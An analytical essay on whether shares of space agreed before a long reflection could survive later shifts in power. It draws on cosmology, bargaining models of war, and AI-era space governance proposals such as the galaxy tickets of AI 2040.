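# Dividing Space Before a Long Deliberation: Can Shares Agreed Early Survive Later Shifts in Power?

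## The pause, the prize and the problem of growing rivals

The long reflection, an idea from the Oxford philosophers William MacAskill and Toby Ord, is a proposed period in which humanity would avoid irreversible steps, above all the settlement of space, while it works out what it values. Much of the debate concerns whether people would reason well during this period and whether rival states and companies would agree to hold one. The proposal also raises a question about property, because when the reflection ends, somebody will take control of the matter and energy beyond the Earth, and the parties that deliberated together will be the ones with claims on it.

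### What the long reflection would postpone

MacAskill described the long reflection in two podcast interviews in 2018, and MichaelA (2020) gathered the main passages in *Quotes about the long reflection*. Humanity would first reduce its risk of extinction to almost nothing. Then perhaps ten billion people, with far better technology and far more knowledge than today, would spend 10,000 years debating what is worth doing. In the second interview the figure was a million years. MacAskill argued for such patience because people have been confident about morality and wrong before. Aristotle thought hard about ethics and still defended slavery, and people today are probably making equally serious mistakes. Spending 10,000 years on reflection before a future of billions of years is like spending a few minutes thinking before choosing a career.

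In *The precipice*, Ord (2020) made the long reflection the middle phase of a strategy for humanity. It comes after "existential security", when the risk of catastrophe is low and stays low, and before humanity sets about fulfilling its potential. Neither philosopher offered a timetable. According to a 2026 essay, *For A Deep Reflection*, Ord has since explained that the proposal was never meant to be exact. The essay accepts that nobody could freeze progress for a thousand years, but argues that this would be unnecessary because AI systems might do more reflection in a few years than unaided humans could in a millennium.

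MacAskill expected people to cure poverty and improve their own reasoning during the reflection. They would put off decisions that close off other options, such as telling a very capable AI system to work out what is right and then do it, which MacAskill called "quite a reckless thing to do". Settling other stars is another such decision. The pause that matters for dividing space is the part of the reflection during which no party may settle or claim space beyond what all have agreed.

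For distant galaxies, the irreversibility comes from physics. The space between groups of galaxies is expanding ever faster, so a light signal sent today can only reach galaxies that now lie within 16.5 billion light years. Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, named this sphere the affectable universe. A ship that travels more than half that distance can never return or send a message home, and only about 2 billion of the sphere's roughly 20 billion galaxies lie within half that distance. Slower ships reach fewer galaxies and lose contact with a smaller share of them, but at half the speed of light, the same reasoning still puts about 70% of the galaxies in range too far away to ever send a message back. Olson (2022), in *A causal limit to communication within an expanding cosmological civilization*, likewise found that much of a fast-expanding civilisation's territory could never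 signal home. Earth would not find out if settlers in those regions did something terrible.

The argument is weaker at shorter distances. Gravity holds the Milky Way and 54 other galaxies together in the Local Group, and light can always cross between them. Settlement at this range is hard to undo because of self-replicating probes, machines that build copies of themselves from whatever they find. One small probe that slipped away could use a star system's material to build industry, then fortifications, and send copies to other systems. Evicting its owner might be possible but take more resources than anyone would commit. That depends on how well a settled system can be defended, which nobody knows yet.

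### Cosmic resources and the price of waiting

Cosmic resources are the matter and energy of the solar system, the galaxy and the other galaxies that ships can still reach. The Sun alone gives off about 4 × 10²⁶ watts, about 30 trillion times the 12 trillion watts or so that humanity uses. By Ord's estimates, the Milky Way shines about 100 billion times as brightly as the Sun, and the affectable universe about a billion times as brightly as the Milky Way. The affectable universe holds between 10²¹ and 10²³ stars.

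These figures are upper limits. The volume that ships can reach grows with the cube of their speed, so a fleet limited to a tenth of the speed of light could reach only a thousandth of the volume it could reach at light speed. About 98% of matter is either dark matter, which no one knows how to use, or gas spread so thinly between the galaxies that collecting it may be hopeless.

The radius of the affectable universe also shrinks by about one light year annually, which removes roughly one part in 5 billion of its volume, or three galaxies. That is thousands of stars a second, but Ord thinks the relative loss is what counts in deciding when to leave, and it is tiny. Waiting MacAskill's 10,000 years would put about two parts in a million of the reachable galaxies out of reach. A million years would lose 0.02% of them, 100 million years about 2%, and a billion years about a fifth. A year of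 waiting would make up for its loss if it raised the speed of the ships, or the odds of surviving to launch them, by one part in 5 billion.

Paul Christiano, a researcher on AI alignment, reached a similar view in 2021. He roughly estimated that each year of delay loses a billionth of the value. That is five times Ord's rate, but a 10,000-year pause would still lose only one part in 100,000.

All of this assumes that dark energy, the unexplained cause of the accelerating expansion, keeps a constant strength, which is now in dispute. The Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument (DESI), a telescope survey that is mapping almost 50 million galaxies, has produced evidence that dark energy is weakening. *A Unified Tracer Analysis of DESI DR2 Baryon Acoustic Oscillations* (2026) puts the evidence for changing dark energy at 3.2 to 3.4 sigma, below the 5 sigma that physicists usually require to announce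 a discovery. *SPT-3G D1* (2026), which adds data from the South Pole Telescope, finds 2.5 to 3.3 sigma, depending on which sample of exploding stars is included. Cosmologists disagree about how to interpret these results. Schilling (2026), in *Dark energy could be fading*, quotes Catherine Heymans of Edinburgh as "very convinced" that the expansion departs from the standard picture, and George Efstathiou of Cambridge as even more confident that the DESI team's interpretation is wrong.

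If the expansion of the universe stopped accelerating, the case for patience would be stronger. *Relaxation Dark Energy* (2026) examines one such model and finds no event horizon, the boundary that sets Ord's limit of 16.5 billion light years. Delay would then put no galaxy permanently out of reach, and we could eventually hear from lost colonies again. A universe that stopped expanding and collapsed would instead set a deadline for everybody, but Schilling calls this a remote possibility and places it in the distant future. We would not lose much by pausing for a few centuries in any of these cases.

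### Growth during the pause

Those figures estimate the loss from a delay that everyone shares. But a party that waits while its rivals launch may lose whatever they reach first, so the pause has to bind everyone. Even if it does, and no ships leave, the parties will end the pause with different strengths from those they had at the start.

*Introducing Plan A* (Alexander, 2026) presents a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, in which the United States and China agree to slow the development of AI together. Even with this slowdown, AI does most of the work, and Rodriguez and Cox (2026), introducing an interview with Kokotajlo, describe growth that roughly doubles the economy every year. Alexander asks what happens if one side grows a bit faster than that. If the American economy grew by 150% a year and the Chinese by 100%, the ratio between them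 would rise by a factor of 1.25 (2.5/2) each year. From equal starts, the American economy would be about 9.3 times (1.25¹⁰) the size of the Chinese after ten years, without either country breaking a promise or using force.

The rates are illustrative, and in the scenario the two governments address the problem by confining AI-driven growth to special zones that both can monitor. But ordinary growth rates also produce large gaps over a long enough period. If two economies start out equal and one grows at 3% a year while the other grows at 2%, the first will be 2.7 times as large after a century and nearly 19 times as large after three centuries, which is a short time by MacAskill's standards. Using AI to compress the reflection into a few years would not obviously solve this, since the AI that speeds up the thinking would also speed up growth.

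This process could end with one party gaining a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to overpower all the others and take whatever it wants. A party could gain that lead by growing openly or by cheating. Alexander reports the forecasters' estimate that inspectors could locate about 98.5% of the world's existing AI chips. If China hid the remaining 1.5% and used them to train the most dangerous military AI it could, the forecasters think it would need somewhat more than a decade to gain such an advantage. That is one reason the scenario proposes finishing the main business of the agreement within a decade or two.

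Alexander thinks a country whose economy is nine times as large "could easily crush its rival", but that conclusion seems too hasty. A much smaller state may be able to deter conquest if its weapons can survive a first strike. Still, a party can benefit from being ahead without having a decisive advantage. It only needs to be strong enough that the others would rather make concessions than test its strength. Later power, meaning the ability at any time after an agreement to take resources by force or extract them by threat, comes in degrees, and each degree may improve a party's bargaining position.

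Suppose two equal parties agree to pause now and split the galaxies after the deliberation, and the split ends up matching their strength at that point. At Alexander's growth rates, the slower party's share falls from a half to just under a tenth in ten years. On Ord's count of 20 billion galaxies, that moves about 8 billion to the faster party. Over the same ten years, the two parties together lose about 30 galaxies to cosmic expansion by waiting.

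Both parties can see from the first day that putting money, talent and computing power into growth will enlarge their claim, and that it will shrink if they put those resources into moral inquiry instead. So each has reason to put growth first, and if both do, they may each finish with the half they started with, having done very little reflection. The rivalry also harms the thinking itself. A government that began to doubt its own cause could hardly risk saying so while its rival was arming, and the doctrines that spread would be those that help a society to win. This is an odd result, because the pause is meant to free people from such pressures.

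Plans that allocate space late face the same problem. In the AI Futures Project's scenario, superintelligent AI arrives in 2040, and an auction divides up the galaxies only after that. If bidders paid with wealth they had built up in the meantime, the auction would favor whoever had grown fastest, unless somebody had fixed the budgets beforehand.

### Pausing competition, or decoupling from it

Christiano's 2021 discussion separates two ways of protecting deliberation from rivalry. The first is a pause, in which two characters, Alice and Bob, would stop fighting, work out what they want, and compete afterwards if they still disagree. Christiano calls this "a tall order" because a true pause would have to halt not only the fighting but also any economic development that could put one of them ahead later. A ban on launching starships would halt much less than that.

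Or they could decouple deliberation from competition, letting the competition continue while making sure it does not affect their conclusions. People have always done a little of this by competing now and planning to reflect later, but years of competition change them. Christiano hopes that trustworthy AI systems could compete on people's behalf. Alice's system would earn money, fend off attacks and gather influence in her name while she deliberated, and once she had decided what she wanted, she would tell it how to use that influence. Pausing is then the special case of decoupling in which the deliberation finishes before the competition begins.

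Christiano favours decoupling on balance but finds part of it frightening, because competition also checks bad thinking. If people's resources did not depend at all on how well they reasoned, they could spend vast amounts on projects that no one really likes on reflection.

The scheme has a gap where space is concerned. An AI guardian can protect Alice's thinking from the contest without protecting her property. If her system grows her holdings at 100% a year and Bob's manages 150%, she can deliberate undisturbed for a decade and end up with a tenth of the total. To remove the incentive to race, one would also have to decouple each party's later power from its final share, the fraction of cosmic resources it actually controls once settlement is under way.

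The obvious device is an advance division, in which the parties agree before the pause begins on who will hold what share after it. In 2018 MacAskill suggested a version that would split the universe into ten billion equal parts, one for each person alive, and let people trade from there. He guessed that each person might get a thousand galaxies, though Ord's count puts the figure at about two. MacAskill thought the outcome could be pretty good, but said there were questions about whether anyone could enforce the split into the future.

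One proposal is to fix each party's share of space before the deliberation, so that later shifts in power don't affect it. Parties whose shares are already safe would have nothing to gain by racing, and Christiano mentions binding rights to space as one way to take competition out of the deliberation. Sceptics reply that a division depends on its enforcement, because a party that has grown ninefold can demand new terms and cannot credibly promise today that it won't. A third position is to delay the division, because people who know so little about space or their own values should keep their options open. The forum post *Carving up the future* calls it "much too soon" to parcel out even the solar system.

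## The case for dividing first

In a comment on his own 2021 discussion, Christiano mentioned "something like secure space rights", by which he meant binding commitments to respect property, never go to war, and divide the cosmos on terms that all could accept. If those commitments held, a party could spend a century thinking and its share would still be intact.

Christiano doubted that anyone could draw up such terms soon. People know so little about how settlement would go that he found it hard to imagine them reaching a compromise directly. He thought it more plausible that they would agree on a procedure for deciding, flexible enough to handle surprises. He also saw little urgency, because minds running at computer speed would experience an "absurdly long subjective time" before anyone left the solar system, and could bargain then. Biological people think too slowly to count on that.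 His tentative best guess was that some of them would go on deliberating on Earth for years or decades, and that others would first reach agreements, at high speed, to keep these slow thinkers from losing out. Such agreements would serve much the same purpose as dividing space in advance.

Part of his doubt can be answered, because agreeing on fractions takes much less knowledge than drawing a map. Two parties who don't know which galaxies are worth having can still promise each other half of whatever proves reachable, and draw the borders after surveying it. One of them could then sort the galaxies into two lots and let the other choose. Fractions would still make sense if ships turned out slower than expected or somebody found a use for dark matter. They don't help decide what an owner may do with a galaxy, or who counts as a party. On those points Christiano's preference for a procedure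 looks right, but the danger is that people won't take the time. *Carving up the future* warns that decisions with cosmic stakes may come very fast once AI takes off.

### Taking the prize out of the race

The simplest argument for dividing first is that it removes the incentive to grow in order to gain a larger share, as long as everyone expects the treaty that fixes the shares to hold.

Economists often model a race as a contest in which each side's share of the prize equals its share of the total spending. Suppose two equal rivals each value the prize at 100, and each spends whatever leaves it best off given what the other spends. Each then spends 25 and gets half the prize. Had they agreed to split the prize equally, they would have saved the combined 50. If they agree beforehand how to divide nine-tenths of the prize and compete only for the rest, each spends 2.5.

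The model probably overstates the benefit of partial agreements. It assumes that each rival can afford to spend the optimal amount, but no government has a budget worth a quarter of the affectable universe. When the prize is worth far more than everything the parties own, a tenth of it may still be enough to make them spend all they have.

A company or state that expects its control of AI to determine its share of the galaxies also has a reason to build more AI and skimp on making it safe. The Space Governance Supplement to the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, the scenario in which the United States and China slow AI together, apparently makes a version of this argument. According to *Contra the AI 2040 Epilogue on Permanent Inequality*, a critical forum post, the supplement warns that people who expect bargaining power to decide the division will compete for advantage during the years of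 fastest AI progress, when they ought to be cooperating to reduce risk.

A division might also make the pause easier to negotiate. 80,000 Hours' *Space governance*, a guide from a career-advice nonprofit, points out that long delays sometimes need more international agreement than anyone can get, and suggests working out in advance how to allocate property in space. The guide presents this as a separate strategy from delay, but a government that fears falling behind during a pause has less reason to refuse one if it would keep its share of galaxies anyway.

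Still, a fixed share removes only one of the rewards for racing. Growth would continue to bring comfort at home, prestige, safety from attack and the means to break the treaty later. Some of the resources worth racing for are also much nearer than other galaxies. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) lists races to seize resources beyond the Earth among the hard-to-reverse challenges that rapid AI progress could bring. In *How to Make the Future Better*, MacAskill explains the worry that a country or company with a temporary technical lead could seize unowned resources within the solar system, where the available energy is about a billion times what the Earth receives from the Sun. It could then permanently outgrow everyone else without using force.

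If a treaty divided the distant galaxies but left the solar system's sunlight and asteroids to whoever took them first, most of the race for resources would continue, and the winner would be in a strong position to reopen the rest of the deal. The treaty has to divide the solar system too, or the parties have to bar claims on it during the deliberation.

To remove the incentive to grow during the pause, the parties would also need to base the shares on facts that nobody can still change, such as a census taken before the signing. If everyone alive at the end of the pause received an equal portion, a state could enlarge its holdings by raising its birth rate, or by copying digital people if the law counted them. Shares based on wealth at the end would reward growth, which is the original problem.

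### Insurance against losing everything

A party that doesn't want to slow the race might still want a division, because it might lose. Fin Moorhouse works out how much a division is worth to such a party in *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026), from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to very advanced AI. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do roughly everything people can.

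In Moorhouse's example, the United States and China each control 10 units of resources. Without a deal, one of them will gain a decisive strategic advantage and end up with 10,000 units, while the other falls to 1. Each side thinks it is equally likely to win or lose. A treaty would instead guarantee each of them 5,000.

The gamble also yields about 5,000 units on average, so the case for the treaty depends on how much each power dislikes risk. Moorhouse assumes that they value resources logarithmically, so every tenfold increase is worth the same amount, whether from 1 unit to 10 or from 1,000 to 10,000. On this scale, 10,000 units have a value of 4 (the logarithm of 10,000 to base 10) and 1 unit has a value of 0. An even chance of each has an expected value of 2, which is the value of 100 units (the square root of 10,000 × 1). The gamble's certainty equivalent, the guaranteed amount that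 a power would value as much as the gamble, is therefore 100 units.

So each power should accept any share above 100 units in place of the race, and the treaty offers each 5,000. Together they need only 200 of the 10,000 units, which leaves a surplus of 9,800. Any split that gives each side more than 1% would be better for both than racing. Because that range is so wide, either side could hold out for nearly everything, and an equal split has the advantage of being obvious.

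Uneven odds change what each side will accept. A side with probability *p* of winning has an expected value of 4*p*, so its certainty equivalent is 10 to the power 4*p*. Half the total is 5,000 units, with a logarithm of about 3.70, so this side will accept an even split if *p* is no more than about 0.92. The same limit applies to its rival, whose probability of winning is 1 − *p*, so *p* must also be at least about 0.08. Outside that range the two sides can still reach a deal, but not an equal one. If one side's probability of winning is 0.99, it would insist on about 91% of the total, while the other would settle for 0.01%.

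The surplus shrinks as one side's chance of winning rises, because a power that is nearly sure of winning has little to insure against. It makes up 98% of the total at even odds, 60% when one side has a 90% chance, 37% at 95% and about 9% at 99%.

### Why waiting costs something

Moorhouse shows that, in this model, delay makes the expected surplus smaller from any starting point, even when one side has poor odds and hopes they will improve. If both sides reason well, the average of their possible future estimates equals their present one. Had they expected America's chances to be better next year, they would already have raised their estimate. The surplus falls faster as the odds move away from even than it rises as they move back, so the possible losses outweigh the possible gains.

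Suppose the odds are even today and that in a year one side or the other will have a 90% chance. The surplus is 9,800 units today and will be about 6,000 next year, whichever side pulls ahead. Suppose instead that America has an 80% chance today and next year will have either 65% or 95%, with equal probability. The surplus today is about 8,400. It would rise to 9,600 if America's chance fell to 65%, but drop to 3,700 if its chance rose to 95%, so next year's average would be about 6,600.

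The leader may still prefer to wait. If the two sides always split the surplus equally, a deal today at 80% odds gives America about 5,800 units and China 4,200. Waiting a year is equivalent to a guaranteed 6,500 for America but only 3,000 for China. That totals 9,500, or 500 less than the 10,000 available today, so China can offer America enough to agree early and still benefit itself. For example, if China offers America 6,600 today and keeps 3,400, both do better than by waiting.

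The parties have reason to divide first because the total is 10,000 units whenever they sign, and waiting replaces a known share with an uncertain one.

The result still holds if some of the assumptions are relaxed. Leaving the loser with a single unit is severe, and a state with nuclear weapons might keep more. If the loser kept 100 units, the gamble would be worth 1,000 to each side at even odds, and the surplus would fall to 8,000. Moorhouse also assumes that both powers agree on the odds, while real governments tend to be optimistic about their own chances. But if each side thought it had an 80% chance of winning, each would want only about 1,600 units, so an even split would still satisfy both.

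### Parties that want as much as they can get

The most important assumption is diminishing returns, meaning that each additional unit is worth less than the one before. A party that values resources linearly regards 10,000 units as exactly twice as good as 5,000. For that party, an even gamble between 10,000 units and 1 is worth 5,000.5 units, half a unit more than the treaty offers, so two such powers have no reason to insure against losing.

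Many attitudes fall between these extremes. One is to value resources by their square root, so that four times as much is twice as good. Forethought uses this scale in a smaller example, and applying it to the great-power gamble gives the middle row of the table.

| How both powers value resources | Certainty equivalent at even odds | Surplus from a deal at even odds | Odds at which an even split suits both |
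|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmically | 100 | 9,800 | About 8% to 92% |
| By the square root | 2,550 | 4,900 | About 30% to 70% |
| Linearly | 5,000.5 | None | None |

With square-root values, insurance is still worth having, but a side with a 75% chance would turn down an even split. Optimism is also a much bigger obstacle to agreement. If two powers with linear values each put their own chances at 60%, they would together demand about 12,000 units when only 10,000 exist.

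Some parties may value resources almost linearly. Someone who wants the universe to contain as many happy lives as possible can create about twice as many with two galaxies as with one. *Contra the AI 2040 Epilogue on Permanent Inequality* argues that self-interest could work in a similar way. People soon tire of extra mansions, but they may not tire of extra years of life, and the energy they control may determine how many years they can live. A government that cares mainly about outranking its rival is another awkward case, because an even split would not put it ahead.

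Still, few governments seem likely to risk a secure half of the affectable universe on a coin toss for all of it. Politicians answer to people who want safety and prosperity, and the output of one star could provide a great deal of both. The logarithmic scale may exaggerate governments' caution, but a linear one seems further from how states behave.

A linear party can still gain from insurance by selling it. Forethought gives the example of Annie, who values resources linearly, and Bob, who values them logarithmically. Each will own 100 units if the total turns out large and 10 if it turns out small, with even odds. They agree that Bob will pay Annie 30 units if the total is large and she will pay him 8 if it is small. Her average holding rises from 55 units to 66, and the certainty equivalent of Bob's position rises from 31.6 to 35.5. A linear great power could make a similar deal with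 a cautious rival. It would refuse an even split but might accept 7,000 of the 10,000 units, and the rival would much prefer the remaining 3,000 to a coin toss.

If both powers are linear, the only gain left comes from avoiding the losses from conflict. Suppose that racing or fighting would destroy a tenth of the prize. At even odds, an even split would then save each side about 500 units, which is a good reason to sign. A leader with an 80% chance of winning would accept half only if conflict would destroy at least three-eighths of the total, though it might accept a larger share in exchange for peace.

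Nobody knows how large these losses would be. War is the obvious source, but unarmed competition could waste a lot too. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) describes settlers using up the energy of stars to push their probes closer to the speed of light, so that they arrive before anyone else. The essay leaves open how quickly anyone could harvest a star for this purpose, so the waste could be trivial or enormous. Hasty AI development is another possible source of loss. If the race carried a 10% risk of an AI catastrophe that left both sides with nothing, it would reduce a linear party's expected holdings by a tenth.

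A partial agreement would also do more to calm a race between powers with diminishing returns. Suppose a treaty guaranteed each side 4,500 units and left the last 1,000 for whichever came out ahead. A power that values units linearly would still be competing for a tenth of the original stake. For a power that values them logarithmically, the difference between 5,500 units and 4,500 is only about 2% of the difference between 10,000 and 1. The parties that most want insurance are therefore also the easiest to persuade not to race.

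### Terms agreed in ignorance

Moorhouse adds a moral argument that borrows from two thought experiments. In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi imagined people choosing how to arrange society without knowing which place in it they would occupy. He argued that rational people would choose the arrangement with the greatest weighted sum of everyone's welfare. The philosopher John Rawls used a similar "veil of ignorance" in 1971 but thought that people behind it would look after whoever ended up worst off. In both versions, people have a selfish reason to be fair because they don't know what position they will hold.

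Powers that don't yet know which of them will win a race each have a reason to leave the loser something worth having, because any of them may turn out to be the loser. Once the result is clear, the terms of any deal depend on what each side can threaten and how well it could manage without one.

The veil of ignorance is thin, though, as Forethought acknowledges, because states know roughly how strong they are when they bargain. In Moorhouse's model, a power with a 90% chance of winning can refuse anything under about 40% of the total, while its rival would be better off accepting 3 units than racing. How fair the division is between those limits depends on the negotiators. Their uncertainty about who would win also doesn't help people outside the negotiations. The United States and China may not know which of them would win, but they both know that Peru would not. An advance division between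 two governments could be fair to both and still leave out most of humanity, unless each gave its share to a wider group.

Moorhouse also values the variety that a division would preserve. If one autocrat controlled everything, nobody could leave, and there would be no other society to show that life could be better. Even two independent systems would allow comparison and some healthy competition. They would also allow moral trade, in which parties with different values each give up something that matters little to them but a lot to the other. For example, one society might agree to ban a practice the other finds abhorrent in return for help with a project of its own.

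This argument depends mostly on the trade and comparison between the two powers. Suppose an onlooker is convinced that one of them would use space badly. An even split gives that power half of the galaxies for certain, while a race would give it a 50% chance of all of them. If the harm grows in proportion to the number of galaxies, the two options are equally bad on average. The split is better only if living alongside a different system improves behaviour, or if the onlooker suspects they have misjudged which power is the bad one. Most people should suspect that, and this doubt is the usual reason for wanting a long reflection.

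Moorhouse finds resource sharing between major powers the most promising of the early agreements considered, but also the hardest to achieve. After discussing several ways to enforce such an agreement, Moorhouse is "more hopeful than not" that one could work.

### The galaxy tickets of AI 2040

The most concrete recent scheme for dividing space is part of *AI 2040: Plan A*, which Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean, Brendan Halstead, Eli Lifland, Ryan Greenblatt and Daniel Kokotajlo published in July 2026. The AI Futures Project calls the scenario a recommendation, not a prediction. The scheme appears in an epilogue and in the Space Governance Supplement, which the project's website lists under "Speculative Analysis". Alexander explains in *Introducing Plan A* that the team kept this material out of the main text because it feared policymakers in Washington would find galaxy auctions too strange.

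Readers' descriptions of the scheme agree in outline. In the forum discussion of *AI 2040 Plan A*, one commenter describes tickets that would give every person, in expectation, about a ten-billionth of the reachable universe. By Ord's count that is two galaxies each, so the scheme closely resembles MacAskill's 2018 suggestion. *Contra the AI 2040 Epilogue on Permanent Inequality* also mentions a plan to reserve 10% of resources for people who had behaved altruistically.

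Ticket holders could sell their claims for assets on Earth, perhaps after a waiting period. The supplement also discusses releasing the claims in stages over many centuries. Another commenter says that owners would have to obey rules against slavery and torture. The supplement suggests that every probe might carry a superintelligent guardian to stop its colony from seizing other people's property. Contributors to *On Owning Galaxies* dispute whether property rights would survive superintelligence.

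The incentive argument favors equal tickets, because a country can't earn more of them by arming or growing faster. Letting holders sell their tickets weakens this advantage because, as in an auction, wealth built up beforehand can still buy a larger final share. How much larger depends on ticket prices. The commenter who described the tickets doubts that there is enough money on Earth to buy out more than a small minority of holders. That would limit buyers with today's wealth, but the AI Futures Project expects the world economy to grow roughly 200-fold during the 2030s. Buyers could then offer far more, although sellers would also be richer and need the money less.

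A bigger difference from an advance division is that the allocation waits for superintelligence. In Alexander's account, the AIs first solve whatever philosophical problems they can and then work out humanity's future in space with human governments. Alexander thinks that if the AIs wanted until 2100 to make sure superintelligence would be safe, people should give them that time. One of the scenario's authors says in the forum discussion that humanity should in practice be "mostly handing off to the AIs" by that point, and that the epilogue only sketches what their solution might look like. This is close to the procedure that Christiano thought more realistic than a direct compromise.

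A late allocation can keep the benefits of an early one. It can still provide insurance if the parties remain unsure who would win. In the scenario, the United States and China raise the permitted level of AI capability at the same time and rate, which is meant to preserve that uncertainty. If the plan worked, the odds might still be close to even in 2040, and most of the surplus would remain. Without such a balance, one side could have a 99% chance of winning by then.

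The incentive to race depends on when people learn the formula, not when they receive their tickets. If the governments had bound themselves in 2030 to equal tickets based on that year's population, they could have issued them in 2040 with much the same effect. But the scenario leaves the formula to the AIs and governments of 2040. A government planning in 2032 would know that some division was coming, but not whether wealth, population or good behaviour would earn it a larger share. It might reasonably try to build up all three, and wealth is the one it already knows how to pursue.

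## The objection that a share is only as safe as its holder is strong

Even if the governments in that scenario agreed on a formula in 2030, they would still have to honour it in 2040, or after a much longer pause, when one might be far stronger than the other. If the stronger one then asked for more, the weaker one would have to agree or fight.

Businesses run a similar risk when they sign a long contract, but they can go to court. Assadi's *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* points out that nobody can currently extract binding commitments from sovereign states. This creates a commitment problem, in which the parties would all gain from a deal but can't trust each other to keep it once circumstances change. The standard account comes from the political scientists Fearon and Powell. Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) asked why rational states fight when war is so wasteful,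 and Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) traced several of the answers to large and rapid shifts in power. Neither paper is about space, but their models fit a treaty over galaxies quite well.

### How far power can move before the deal breaks

Fearon starts with two parties bargaining over $100. Either can start a fight, which costs each $20 and gives each an even chance of winning the whole sum. Fighting is therefore worth $30 on average to each party (half of $100, minus $20), and both do better with any split that gives each more than $30. They have no reason to fight unless something stops them from agreeing on a split or keeping to it.

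The same reasoning applies to a division of space between two parties, A and B. Let *s* be the share that A holds under the treaty, *p* A's chance of winning a war, and *a* and *b* the costs of war to A and B, as fractions of the prize. A expects *p* − *a* from fighting, so it keeps the treaty as long as *s* is at least *p* − *a*. B expects 1 − *p* − *b* from fighting and holds 1 − *s* under the treaty, so it keeps the treaty as long as *s* is at most *p* + *b*. If *s* lies between those limits, the treaty is self-enforcing, meaning that each party prefers to keep it even with no outside enforcer.

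With equal shares and war costs of 0.1 each, the division survives while *p*, A's chance of winning, stays between 0.4 and 0.6. If *p* rises to 0.58, a war would bring A 0.48 on average, less than the half it already has, so B can ignore A's threats. If *p* reaches 0.65, a war is worth 0.55 to A, and B would rather give up another twentieth of the prize than fight. An advance division therefore protects final shares from small shifts in power but not from large ones.

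Unequal economic growth could use up this margin quickly. As a crude illustration, suppose each party's chance of winning equals its share of their combined output. If the two economies started equal and grew by 150% and 100% a year, the rates in Alexander's example, the faster-growing party's chance of winning would pass 0.6 before the end of the second year. At growth rates of 3% and 2%, this would take about 42 years, which is still a very small part of a 10,000-year reflection.

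The initial division also matters. In an earlier model, Powell (1996) found that war is least likely when the distribution of territory mirrors the distribution of power, and that it generally becomes more likely as the two diverge. This is a problem for galaxy tickets and for MacAskill's ten billion equal portions. The United States has about 4% of the world's people. If its government cared only about the American share and thought it had an even chance of taking everything, its 0.04 would be only a tenth of the 0.4 it could expect from fighting. An equal division among people might be unstable from the day it was signed, while giving two great powers half each would be stable but much less fair.

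The calculation also assumes that whoever wants new terms has to start the war. Later in his paper, Fearon lets A take what it wants, and B has to decide whether to fight. At even odds, A could take 0.05 of the prize from B's half, and B would accept the remaining 0.45 because fighting would bring it only 0.4. A party that can seize things before anyone stops it can gain up to *b* without becoming any stronger.

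### Why the weaker side might fight first

Now suppose both parties expect A's chance of winning to rise from 0.5 to 0.8 by the end of the pause. A could then expect 0.7 from a war and would accept nothing less, so B would have at most 0.3. B can foresee this on the day of signing, when a war would still bring it 0.4, so it does better to fight at once, even though both sides would prefer a lasting equal split to war.

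More generally, suppose A's chance of winning rises from *p*₁ to *p*₂. A will later leave B at most 1 − *p*₂ + *a*, while B can expect 1 − *p*₁ − *b* from fighting now. Preventive war is therefore better for B when the expected shift in the odds, *p*₂ − *p*₁, exceeds the combined cost of war, *a* + *b*. The table shows what happens to an equal split when the odds start out even and *a* and *b* are both 0.1.

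| A's chance of winning after the pause | Least A will then accept | Most B can keep | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.50 | The equal split holds |
| 0.65 | 0.55 | 0.45 | A gets new terms without a war |
| 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.30 | B prefers to fight before the shift |
| 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.15 | B prefers to fight before the shift |

It takes a smaller shift in power to endanger B's share than to endanger peace. Once the shift exceeds 0.1, A can reopen the treaty, but B will accept the loss rather than fight until the shift exceeds 0.2.

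These figures are the best case for B, because they assume that A asks only for the least it would accept. In Fearon's model, the rising state makes the demands and takes *p* + *b*, the most that its rival will tolerate. At *p* = 0.8 that is 0.9, which leaves B with 0.1. B could limit A to 0.7 if it could commit to fighting over anything more, but Fearon notes that the declining side can't make that commitment either. If A will take everything it can and can't compensate B beforehand, even a small shift gives B a reason to fight early.

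Powell lets the declining side make the offers instead. He also assumes that war destroys a fraction *d* of the whole prize, so each side's loss depends on its chance of winning. For very patient parties, war then follows when (*p*₂ − *p*₁)(1 − *d*) is greater than *d*. If war destroys a fifth of the prize, the chance of winning has to shift by more than 0.25, compared with 0.2 in the simpler version. The threshold depends on the details, but a large enough shift breaks the deal in every version.

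The argument holds even if A isn't greedy and B doesn't expect an invasion. Fearon stresses that the declining state fights because it fears the peace it will have to accept later. His example is 1914, when German leaders worried about the growth of Russian power. Russia might have wished to promise restraint in the Balkans to avoid a preventive attack. But once Russia had grown stronger, Austria would have had to tolerate a more aggressive Russian policy, and Russia would have been tempted to pursue one. Fearon thinks such a promise was too obviously unenforceable to be worth proposing. He claims only that this logic made German leaders much more willing to risk war, not that it caused the war by itself.

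The model leaves out honour, and some governments keep promises even when breaking them would benefit them. If A would give up a tenth of the prize to avoid breaking its word, it would keep an equal split until its chance of winning passed 0.7. But B has to believe that A has this scruple and will keep it. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), which considers how the United States could reassure its rivals about advanced AI, calls this the type shift problem. Rivals may accept that America's present intentions are benign but doubt that they would last once it had overwhelming power.

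A long reflection is supposed to change what people value, which makes this doubt more reasonable. After three centuries of moral inquiry, A's leaders might decide that B's plans for its galaxies were monstrous and that keeping the old treaty would be wrong. They might instead become more generous than the people who signed the treaty, but B can't know in advance which will happen.

### Nothing to pay with until the pause is over

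In both Fearon's and Powell's models, a rising state that is still weak can try to prevent war by giving its rival more than the rival could otherwise expect, to make up for its own later demands. It can't give more than there is to divide at the time, but this may be enough for two states that share a yearly income from land or trade. With space, almost everything to be divided arrives after the pause, so a rising state has little to give before then.

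In the earlier case where A's chance rises to 0.8, B needs 0.4 of the total to be as well off as it would be after fighting, but expects to keep only 0.3 of whatever the parties divide later. If a seventh of the prize were available at signing and A gave B all of it, B would end up with exactly 0.4 (0.143 + 0.3 × 0.857). But even the whole Milky Way is only about a billionth of the prize, so A could give B everything on Earth and all the Sun's energy without measurably closing the gap.

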